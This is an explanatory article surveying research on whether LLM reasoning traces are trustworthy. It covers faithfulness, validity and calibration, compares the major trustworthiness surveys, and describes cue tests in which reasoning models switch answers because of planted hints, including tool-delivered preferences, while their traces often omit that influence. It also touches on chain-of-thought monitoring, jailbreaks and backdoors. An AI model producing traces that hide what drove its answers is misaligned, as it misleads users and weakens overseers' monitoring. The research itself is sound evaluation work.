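# Trustworthiness of reasoning in large language models: what the surveys cover and what is unresolved

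## What a reasoning trace is and what it means to trust one

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked a hard question, it often produces intermediate steps before its answer, including sub-results, checks and failed attempts. Researchers call this passage a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. It resembles a student's working on an exam paper, and people use it similarly, to decide whether to believe the answer.

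A reasoning trace can be correct in every line and still reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. It can also accurately show how the model made a mistake. Researchers therefore treat trust in a trace as several separate questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

### From question to trace to answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as

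$$T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is the prompt, $C$ is the accompanying context, such as worked examples or retrieved documents, $T$ is the trace and $A$ is the answer. The formula doesn't show the order in which the model produces $T$ and $A$. The model first draws $T$ from $p(T \mid x, C)$, one token at a time, with each token depending on $x$, $C$ and the earlier tokens of $T$. It then draws $A$ from $p(A \mid x, C, T)$.

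Much of the difficulty comes from that last expression. The answer can depend on the trace $T$, but it can also depend on the question and the context, and it need not depend on $T$ at all. The prompt alone may nearly determine the answer before the model writes any of the trace.

There is good reason to expect models to rely on the trace for hard problems. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues also note that this argument covers only tasks that need many steps in sequence, and that it does not guarantee that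 all the relevant reasoning appears in the text or that people can understand what does.

A model can be prompted or trained to produce a reasoning trace. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user may show the model a few solved problems with the working written out, or add "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long trace before every answer, so the user doesn't need to ask for one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the standard early examples. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and the chat models they were built from, so the difference lies in the training.

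An important part of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models. A simple program checks the final answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise. Training then makes rewarded outputs more likely, including their traces, even though the program never checked the traces.

Korbak and colleagues argue that when an ordinary chat model writes a chain of thought on request, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Training that rewards only the answer puts no such direct pressure on the trace, which may then contain things that the developers would have penalised in the answer. In practice, training often rewards more than the answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement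 learning*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for correct answers and for correctly placing the tags that separate reasoning from answer. For R1, they added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and for some prompts a second model scored the whole response for safety, including the reasoning. R1's traces were therefore under some direct pressure, so "unchecked" describes R1-Zero better than R1.

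Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prefer "intermediate tokens" to "reasoning trace", because the latter suggests both that the text resembles the steps a person would take and that it shows how the model works. "Reasoning trace" is still in common use, and using it need not commit anyone to either claim. Tests of faithfulness are meant to establish whether the second is true.

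### The questions one can ask of a trace

The easiest thing to check is whether $A$ is right, which can be done without the trace. Validity concerns whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, find two definitions in use. In factual and commonsense questions, a step usually counts as valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics and logic, validity more often means that the calculation or inference in the step is correct. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that the steps must also agree with one another and with the conclusion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, criticise training methods that grade a whole response by its answer, because a response can reach the right answer through invalid steps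 or a wrong answer despite some valid ones.

Plausibility and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The common definitions go back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language-processing systems in general and predates chain-of-thought prompting. Recent work on traces, such as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), still starts from this distinction.

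Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. People need the explanation because they don't already know how the model works, so their ratings of a trace measure how plausible it is. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given model and kind of input. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a trace "reflects the process", and some use "faithful" to mean that a text agrees with its source.

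The remaining questions concern how a model behaves over many runs. Consistency is agreement across repeated samples of the same question or across versions of it that mean the same thing; the term also covers agreement between the reasoning a model states and what it then does. Robustness is the stability of correct performance when someone alters the input in a way that should not defeat a competent solver. Wang and colleagues concentrate on the hostile case, in which an attacker adds noise in order to draw out a false answer, but harmless clutter can serve as a test too. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success. If $c$ is the confidence that the model attaches to an answer, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

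$$P(A \text{ is correct} \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value of $p$, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right.

### One question, several traces

Here is an invented multiple-choice question.

> A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20% and later raises the reduced price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original? (A) It is the same. (B) It is 4% lower. (C) It is 4% higher. (D) It is 2% lower.

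The correct option is B. Suppose that a certain model, with nothing but this question in front of it, answers A. The user then adds a hint: "My maths professor says it's B." In the notation above, $x$ is the same as before and $C$ has gained a sentence. The model now answers B and produces this trace:

> If the original price is 100, a 20% cut brings it to 80. A 20% rise on 80 adds 16, which gives 96. That is 4 less than 100, so the final price is 4% lower.

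Every step is valid, and the trace reads well. But suppose that when the user changes the hint so that the professor favours D, the model answers D, with an equally tidy calculation that contains an error. Suppose also that when an experimenter restores the original hint, deletes the calculation and makes the model answer immediately, it still answers B. In that case, the professor's opinion determined the answer, and the calculation had no effect on it. The original trace is valid and plausible but unfaithful, because it presents the calculation as the basis for the answer and never mentions the professor.

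Even a careful reader could not have detected this from the trace, because the text contains no flaw. Detecting it required comparing runs. The reader is not harmed here, because B is right and anyone can check the sum. The risk arises when readers cannot check the working, because a tidy trace may then be their only reason to believe the answer, and the hint may be wrong.

Without the experimenter's deletion, the verdict would be less clear, because the hint might only have prompted the model to do the sum properly. In that case, the sum did produce the answer, and the trace left out only what prompted the model to do it. Nwadike and colleagues cite work arguing that an unmentioned hint can act through the trace in roughly this way, and researchers disagree on whether to call such a trace unfaithful.

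Now take away the hint and go back to the model's first answer, A. Suppose that it came with this trace:

> The price goes down by 20% and then up by 20%. A cut and a rise of the same size cancel out. So the final price equals the original.

Suppose also that the answer depends on the second sentence. When an experimenter replaces it with the remark that 20% of the reduced price is a smaller sum, the model answers B. The trace is faithful because it shows what produced the original answer, but its reasoning is wrong, since a cut and a rise of the same percentage do not cancel. A hurried reader might find it plausible. Someone who wants to know why the model fails on percentages would learn more from this trace than from the flawless calculation, because this one contains the mistake.

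A faithful trace can also contain bad reasoning. If the professor now backs D, a model might write that its own sum gives B but that a professor should know better, and then answer D. This is a weak mathematical argument, but it may be an exact report of what changed the answer, and it lets the reader see which sentence to discount.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that an answer may also depend heavily on a trace that is too vague to check. For example, removing the trace "Apply the two changes in order and compare" might well change the answer, but the trace contains no number that anyone could verify. They argue that a trace can be read as an account of how the model solved the problem only if the answer depends on it and an outsider could use it to reach the same answer.

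The coat example also illustrates the other properties. If the shop raises the price first and cuts it afterwards, the result is still 96, so a model that answers B to one version and A to the other is inconsistent. A model that answers A to both is consistent but wrong. A model is not robust if it stops answering correctly when the question includes irrelevant details, such as that the coat is blue and that three others hang beside it. Calibration has to be measured over many questions. If the model answers B with 90% confidence, one correct answer hardly tests that figure, so we need to collect many answers given at 90% confidence and count how many are correct.

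### Who relies on the trace

Yu and colleagues note that a clear, checkable trace helps users decide whether to trust an answer, find any error in it and learn from the solution. These uses depend mostly on validity, but calibration helps when users cannot follow the steps. *ReFIne* (2025) accordingly defines trustworthy reasoning as requiring both a clear, faithful trace and a well-calibrated estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, so that users know when to be careful. Users may not see $T$ itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from its "representation", the form in which an interface organises and displays it, and a poor display can hide an error from readers even when the trace is accurate.

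Plausibility is the quality of an explanation most likely to mislead users. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that people may over-rely on convincing explanations even when these are incorrect, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examines the related case of users who keep trusting a model because they have not noticed the flaw in its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this situation.

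They also describe an imaginary system that highlights sensible words in the input when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, even though the highlights have no connection with how it reached its answers. So a trace's usefulness to people is not evidence that it is faithful.

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model for safety or tests what it can do, needs the trace to reveal problems with the model or the test. Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read traces for signs of intent to misbehave, and evaluators to read them for signs that a test has gone wrong, for example because the model had memorised the answers or because its trace mentions being tested. Whether the reasoning is valid hardly matters here, since a monitor can catch even a badly reasoned plan to cheat if the plan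 appears in the text. Outsiders depend on the trace all the more because companies often withhold the weights and internal activations of their leading models, as Nwadike and colleagues observe.

Developers use traces to find out why a model fails, and sometimes to train the next one. For debugging, they need faithfulness, as the second coat trace showed. Validity also matters, especially in agents, which are models that act through software tools. Nwadike and colleagues point out that one wrong intermediate step can spoil later actions even when the final answer is correct.

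These needs can conflict. A company that shows traces to the public has a reason to train them to look safe and respectable, and Korbak and colleagues expect that this could make them less useful to a monitor. But visible traces would also let users notice and report problems. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing them.

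## How the surveys divide the subject

Wang and colleagues noted that surveys of language-model safety covered little about reasoning, and that surveys of reasoning covered little about trust. Their September 2025 survey therefore examined how the ability to reason affects a model's trustworthiness, using papers published up to 30 June 2025. It covers o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but nothing from the fifteen months since that cutoff. They marked the September version as work in progress.

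Wang and colleagues report that reasoning, as a technique, can help to reduce false statements, detect harmful content and resist misleading input, but that models trained to reason are often as vulnerable as other models, or more so, in safety, robustness and privacy. These can both be true because "reasoning" can mean a tool, as when a developer has a model think through whether a request is harmful, or a feature of the model under test. Much of the survey discusses these separately. For example, its treatment of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) separates the use of reasoning in attack and defence from attacks on reasoning models and the defences for them.

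### Five dimensions

Wang and colleagues divide trustworthiness into truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Truthfulness has two parts, hallucination and faithfulness. Hallucination is output that reads well but conflicts with the input, the context or the facts. They sort measures of faithfulness by whether the experimenter alters the reasoning trace, the input, the model's parameters or nothing.

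Safety here mostly means the safety of the content a model produces. The topic has four parts: assessments of how vulnerable models are, jailbreaks, alignment and backdoors. Alignment here means further training to make a model handle harmful requests properly, and this part also covers the "safety tax", the general ability a model loses through safety training. Backdoors are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour.

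Robustness covers hostile noise in the input, overthinking (getting stuck in repetitive reasoning) and underthinking (skipping reasoning that is needed). Fairness has no subdivisions. Privacy is divided by where the problem originates. "Model-related" work covers making a model forget training data and protecting models and data from copying. "Prompt-related" work covers what a model can infer or reveal from the text and images a user supplies.

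### Older and narrower surveys

*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predates the first reasoning models. It divides trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 subcategories, and measures eight of the subcategories on several widely used models. It treats reasoning as one of the things a trustworthy model should do well, and puts it in the same category as explainability. Wang and colleagues instead ask how reasoning affects the other aspects of trustworthiness.

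*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, last revised in March 2024) proposes eight principles of trustworthiness based on a review of 600 papers. It finds some earlier taxonomies incomplete and others so finely divided that their subcategories overlap, which makes it hard to build tests from them. It tests 16 models on six of its principles, using more than 30 datasets, and only discusses the other two, transparency and accountability.

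All five of Wang and colleagues' dimensions share a name with one of Sun and colleagues' six, but the contents differ. Under truthfulness, Sun and colleagues test whether a model flatters its user, and they have no heading for faithful reasoning. Their robustness tests include natural noise and unfamiliar kinds of task, whereas Wang and colleagues concentrate on attacks. Under privacy, Sun and colleagues check whether models leak personal details from company emails, while Wang and colleagues include watermarks that prove who owns a model. Robustness results from the two works may therefore concern unrelated things.

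Two surveys from 2025 are narrower and more detailed. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers only safety, which it sorts into risks, attacks and defences. (The two Wang surveys have different first authors.) Lee and Hockenmaier cover how to judge the steps of a reasoning trace, whatever the model or the use.

| Survey | Subject | Main divisions | New measurements |
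|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Trustworthiness of language models in general | Reliability; safety; fairness; resistance to misuse; explainability and reasoning; adherence to social norms; robustness | Yes, for 8 of 29 subcategories |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Trustworthiness of language models in general | Truthfulness; safety; fairness; robustness; privacy; machine ethics; transparency; accountability | Yes, for the first six, on 16 models |
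| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Safety of reasoning models | Four risks (harmful requests, agents, languages, images); four attacks (reasoning length, wrong answers, prompt injection, jailbreaks); three defences (alignment, measures at run time, guard models) | No |
| Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025 | Quality of the steps in a trace | Factuality ("groundedness" in an early version); validity; coherence; utility | No, but they reanalyse published scores |
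| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of reasoning on trustworthiness | Truthfulness; safety; robustness; fairness; privacy | No |

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a newer survey, *Towards a mechanistic understanding of large reasoning models* (2026), whose subtitle gives its scope as training, inference and failures. *Lie to Me* (2026) claims that surveys of large reasoning models have not included faithfulness as something to evaluate. That may be true of the surveys it cites, but Wang and colleagues devote four subsections to faithfulness.

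### What the divisions do

Wang and colleagues define truthfulness as how accurately a system represents information, facts and results. Faithfulness fits this definition if a trace is treated as the model's report about itself, since such a report can be true or false. But a trace also contains claims about the world. In the coat example, the trace included the false claim that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel out, but it accurately described how the model got its answer. It therefore counts both for and against truthfulness.

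Faithfulness and correctness are easy to confuse in practice. Among the measures that alter nothing, Wang and colleagues list one by Xu and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Xu and colleagues call a response faithful if its answer and its reasoning are both correct. Li and colleagues also call it faithful if both are incorrect. Both measures depend only on correctness, so the coat trace passes them because its answer and calculation were correct, even though it concealed the professor's influence.

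In an early version of their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier classify faithfulness differently. They note that many researchers use the word for agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which Lee and Hockenmaier count as groundedness and validity. When it means accuracy about the model's internal process, they assign it to coherence, because they consider an answer unfaithful if the earlier steps do not support it. The concealing coat trace also passes this test, since the calculation supports the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies here, because a reader can check for support without knowing how the model works.

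Wang and colleagues' scheme has no separate dimension for calibration or consistency. Both appear under other topics, mostly as ways to detect other faults. One method of detecting hallucinations uses the uncertainty of the answer and the consistency of the reasoning as warning signs. One test of faithfulness asks a comparison question in both directions ("Is X greater than Y?", then "Is Y greater than X?") and counts it against the model if the answer stays the same. This coverage doesn't show how consistent reasoning models are, or whether reasoning makes their stated confidence more accurate.

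Liu and colleagues' older scheme had a place for these questions, with headings for inconsistency and miscalibration under reliability. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026) describes reliability as producing correct, truthful and consistent output. The references in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* also include two relevant papers that came out before Wang and colleagues' cut-off: a 2024 survey of confidence and calibration in language models, and a January 2025 paper whose title claims that reasoning makes models more self-confident even when they are wrong.

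The surveys also disagree about what belongs to safety. Wang, Liu and colleagues include overthinking attacks, in which attackers plant puzzles that waste a model's computation, while Wang and colleagues put these attacks under robustness. Wang, Liu and colleagues also have a section on agents that break rules or deceive in pursuit of a goal. Wang and colleagues have no such section, and mention monitoring traces for this behaviour only in passing, under alignment and backdoors. The broader survey therefore has little on whether traces can help to catch a misbehaving agent, which is Korbak and colleagues' main concern.

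Safety takes up the most room in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Going by the reference numbers under each heading, they cite roughly 79 works on safety, 42 on truthfulness, 29 on robustness, 9 on privacy and 7 on fairness. Safety runs to about eight pages, while fairness and privacy share two. Wang and colleagues note that there are fewer evaluations of fairness and privacy, so the imbalance probably partly reflects the literature. But each chapter ends with a general conclusion in much the same tone, even though the fairness chapter draws on only about seven works.

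### How to read a summary sentence

All of this bears on how much weight a sentence in such a survey can carry. Wang and colleagues wrote a narrative survey, which means that they read the papers and described the findings in words. They give a cut-off date but no search terms and no rules for including a paper, and they do not combine results statistically. A meta-analysis does combine them. In its simplest form, study $i$ supplies an estimate $\hat\theta_i$ with sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the pooled estimate is

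$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat\theta_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

More precise studies get more weight. The formula assumes that every study estimates the same quantity $\theta$. More elaborate versions let the true value vary between studies, but the studies must still measure the same kind of thing.

Wang and colleagues write that, according to recent studies, reasoning models trained with RLVR show "significantly higher faithfulness" than non-reasoning models. Of the three studies they cite, two inserted cues into questions and checked whether the trace mentioned their influence, and the third used the reversed comparisons described above. Suppose a hypothetical model's trace omits the cue's influence in 60 of the 100 cases where the cue changed the answer, and the model gives the same answer to both versions of a comparison in 5 of 100 pairs. Averaging the two rates to get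 32.5% would be meaningless, because the 60% is a share of the answers that a cue had changed, whereas the 5% is a share of all pairs of questions.

So "significantly" cannot refer to a statistical test across the three studies, because nobody ran one. Earlier in the same subsection, Wang and colleagues cite only one of the three for the comparison with non-reasoning models, and cite the other two as evidence that reasoning models are still unfaithful. Right after the statement about RLVR, they warn that findings on what affects faithfulness may conflict because the methods and models differ. *RFEval* (2026) has since reported that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training can reduce faithfulness even when accuracy is maintained. The original statement is best used to find the three papers.

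Counting papers does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues cite many studies to support their finding that open reasoning models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, but at least six of these tested DeepSeek-R1 or models derived from it. Those six tell us much more about that family of models than about reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* describes a similar problem with tests of faithfulness, which it says have almost entirely covered proprietary models or a single open family, typically DeepSeek.

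Details can also change when a survey summarizes a study. Both Wang surveys report a 21.7% gap in the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek models, and both attribute it to Ying and colleagues, apparently to the same study. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* describes it as the average gap between attacks in English and in Chinese, while Wang and colleagues' survey describes it as the average gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who wants to use the figure has to check the original study.

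Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on all 16 models, so their results are easier to compare with one another. They report that trustworthiness and usefulness generally rise together. However, the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the finding is weak evidence about models that write a long reasoning trace before answering.

### What Wang and colleagues want next

Wang and colleagues end with three proposals, starting with standard measures of faithfulness. Besides the contradictory results, they point to a conflict between faithfulness and robustness, two of their own dimensions. If an experimenter corrupts a step of the trace and a strong model still gives the right answer, a common test counts the model as less faithful because its answer did not depend on the trace. But one would also expect a robust model to recover from a corrupted step. A measure that can't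 separate unfaithfulness from robustness will tend to give models lower scores for being good at the task. Wang and colleagues call removing this bias a critical open problem and don't propose a solution.

The surveys also call for more research into why safety training works. Developers can make a reasoning model safer by training it on examples of how to reason through harmful requests. They still rely on trial and error to decide how to write those examples, how to mix data from different sources, and whether to begin with supervised training before reinforcement learning. When a method does well, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the learning algorithm and how much from better examples.

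The remaining proposal is finer benchmarks. Most safety benchmarks draw on a narrow set of related attacks, so their test items are similar and success rates are often very high or very low. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed on 100% of one set. A test cannot rank weak models if attacks succeed against all of them close to 100% of the time. Results can also change with the wording of a prompt or with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, which makes experiments harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues ask in particular for more work on fairness and on the inference of private information. None of the proposals covers calibration.

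## Tests of whether the trace admits what influenced the answer

In the coat example, a professor's opinion decided the answer, but the trace never mentioned it. A cue test checks for the same pattern across many questions. The experimenter adds a known influence, called a cue or a hint, to the prompt and counts how often the trace acknowledges it. The test doesn't require looking inside the model, because the experimenter knows exactly how the prompts with and without the cue differ.

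### The cue test step by step

The experimenter first asks the model a set of multiple-choice questions without cues and records its answers. The experimenter then repeats each question with a cue pointing to an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D," and keeps only the cases in which the model switched to that option. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace from each of these cases and decides whether the model acknowledged the cue there.

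Suppose an experimenter asks 100 questions, 40 answers move to the cued option, and 10 of those 40 traces admit the cue. The admission rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate leaves out the other 60 questions, so it doesn't measure how easily the cue sways the model. A model that switched only 4 of its 100 answers and admitted the cue in one of those traces would also score 25%, although it is much harder to mislead.

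*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example of a trace that admits what influenced the answer and one that does not. The question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answers "Mississippian", but switches to "Hohokam" when a professor favours that option. In the trace that counts as an admission, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In the other, it just writes that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds.

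The results depend heavily on what the judge counts as an admission. Chua and Evans required the trace to describe the cue's effect on the answer, so a trace that only repeated the professor's view did not pass. When they reworded the judge's instructions, the absolute rates changed by similar amounts for all the models. Judges can also disagree considerably about the same traces.

### Switches that happen by chance

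Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, because sampling is random or because any change of wording can alter a close decision. The cue did not cause such a switch, but the simple calculation counts a trace that doesn't mention the cue as a failure. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) therefore corrects the rate for chance. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a correction of this kind as a normalisation factor $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1.

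The reasoning is simple if $\alpha$ stands for the share of switches that the cue really caused. Provided that chance switches never come with an admission, the corrected rate is

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{F_{\text{raw}}}{\alpha}.$$

Experimenters cannot observe $\alpha$ directly, but they can estimate it roughly from switches to the options that the cue did not favour. Suppose that each of the 100 questions has four options: the model's original answer, the cued option and two uncued ones. If 8 answers moved to the uncued options, or 4 for each, then about 4 of the 40 switches to the cued option probably happened by chance too. The cue explains the other 36, so $\alpha = 0.9$ and the corrected rate is 10/36, or about 28%. The estimate assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, which is reasonable on average if the experimenter picks the cued option at random.

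Chua and Evans measured how often answers change without a cue. They put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of each question and found that 1% to 4% of answers changed. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 1.3%, compared with 18.7% when the prompt included a professor's opinion. Even if all the background changes had been to the cued option, excluding them would raise R1's admission rate only from 59% to about 64%. Chance matters more for weak cues. One cue changed only 2.2% of the answers of a Gemini reasoning model whose background rate was 1.4%, so chance could account for more than half of those changes.

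Another approach is to design the test so that the model's answer is unlikely to match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model would rarely guess the hinted answer.

### Results with planted cues

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and planted features in the prompts, such as a positional pattern in the answers to the worked examples or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The models' answers followed these features, but their explanations gave other reasons. The models were of the GPT-3.5 generation and wrote out their reasoning only when asked. The later studies test whether reasoning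 models do better.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary chat models, using seven cues and exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3, because both come from the same base model.

| Cue | R1: answers moved | R1: of these, cue admitted | V3: answers moved | V3: of these, cue admitted |
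|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 18.7% | 59.4% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in the worked examples | 12.9% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| A white square used in the same way | 8.2% | 22.2% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| A long argument for one option | 10.5% | 34.1% | 15.1% | 0% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 9.2% | 6.4% | 21.7% | 0% |
| A worked example with the wrong answer | 9.5% | 25.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
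| The user doubts the answer and asks "Are you sure?" | 4.5% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

R1 has a higher admission rate than V3 on every cue but the last, yet for six of the seven cues, its reasoning usually doesn't admit the cue's influence when its answer switches. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, so a model will cite a professor but not a user's doubts. Telling the chat models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly raise their admission rates.

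A model could score well on this test by crediting the professor every time, whether or not the professor changed its answer. Chua and Evans checked for this by also looking at questions on which the answer had not switched. With the professor cue, the Gemini reasoning model had the highest admission rate of the three, at 68%. But the professor had changed the answer in only 24% of the traces that credited him, compared with 63% for R1. The F1 score combines the two rates $r$ (switches admitted) and $q$ (admissions that were true) as $2rq/(r+q)$. Gemini has the lowest F1 score of the three at 36%, behind QwQ at 55% and R1 at 61%. The usual cue test counts only omissions, so it misses false admissions, which can be just as misleading.

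Chen, Benton and colleagues planted six kinds of cue in questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* reports that they found admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that admitted it, so length is not a sign of openness.

*Lie to Me* (Richard Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. It used the same six kinds of cue on 498 questions, and all the cues for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. The five kinds of cue that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an admission in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have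 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The kind of cue made almost as much difference as the model. Traces admitted the cue's influence in only 35.5% of switches when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and in 53.9% when it said that a professor favoured the option. The rate was 69.9% for an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, 77.7% for a claim about what the automatic grader expected, and 79.4% for an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. Young suggests that models are less likely to acknowledge social pressure than rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag ethical violations, but he did not test that explanation.

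The overall admission rate also depends on how often each cue changed answers. The grader and unauthorised-access cues produced 59% of the switches and had the highest admission rates. Weighting the five cues equally would give an average of 63% instead of 69.7%. A model's place in the ranking may therefore partly reflect which cues changed its answers. Young's rate is a raw ratio, uncorrected for chance, which matters most for the earlier-conversation cue because it changed only about 11% of answers.

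DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three studies. Its acknowledgement rate is 59% with Chua and Evans's professor cue, 39% over Chen, Benton and colleagues' six cues, and 74.8% in Young's study. Young gives several possible reasons why his result is higher than the 39%. His cues were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access told the model outright to use the information. The company serving R1 may also have updated it, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. These rates are best used to compare models within one study.

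Young also searched for cue-related words in the traces and in the final responses that users read. The words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He calls this suppression, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A keyword shows only that the text mentions the cue, and a short response may omit the cue because it omits most of the reasoning. Still, users who see only the response usually couldn't learn about the cue.

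### Preferences that arrive through a tool

In the studies above, the cue is part of the conversation with the user. But an agent also reads emails, documents and notes that its software tools return, and these may reveal what the user would like to hear. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether it matters where and how the model learns of such a preference. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue reveals the user's political leaning. The cue appears, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It either summarises the preference or consists of raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model has to infer it.

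These questions have no correct option, so instead of using the switch, Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model took a stance on a scenario with the cue but not without it. A judge read the answer without the trace and decided whether it followed the preference. Separately, the same judge read the trace without the answer and decided whether the model stated an intention to tailor the response, which required more than mentioning the preference.

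They also combined the admission rate with how often the cue worked. If $f$ is the share of cued cases in which the answer follows the preference, and $v$ is the share of those whose trace records the decision, then the share of cases with an unrecorded influence is

$$u = f(1 - v).$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those traces record the decision, the other 60% omit it, so $u$ is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Unlike the plain admission rate, $u$ also depends on how often the cue sways the model.

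Gema and colleagues ran 5,000 cued prompts on 15 open-weight models from eight families. All 15 recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap in $v$ between tool and message ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed preferences that came from tools, so few of its answers had an unrecorded influence despite the large gap. On the combined measure $u$, the tool condition was worse for every model, by 0.03 to 0.21.

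To check whether raw emails are harder to understand than a summary, Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference in each cue and rate its clarity. All 11 identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. After an adjustment for clarity, explicit cues still had an advantage in $v$ of 0.13 to 0.14. The reason for the gap between tools and messages is less clear. Models may have learned during training to treat tool output differently, or they may only report it differently.

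A system prompt that asked the model to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from user messages increased, so the change was not really an improvement. The experiment did not test which tools a model would choose to consult, because the researchers wrote the tool call in advance.

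### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

A model might handle a planted cue differently from the influences it meets in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They used the reversed comparisons described earlier, asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Each trace may seem reasonable on its own, even if the two answers contradict each other.

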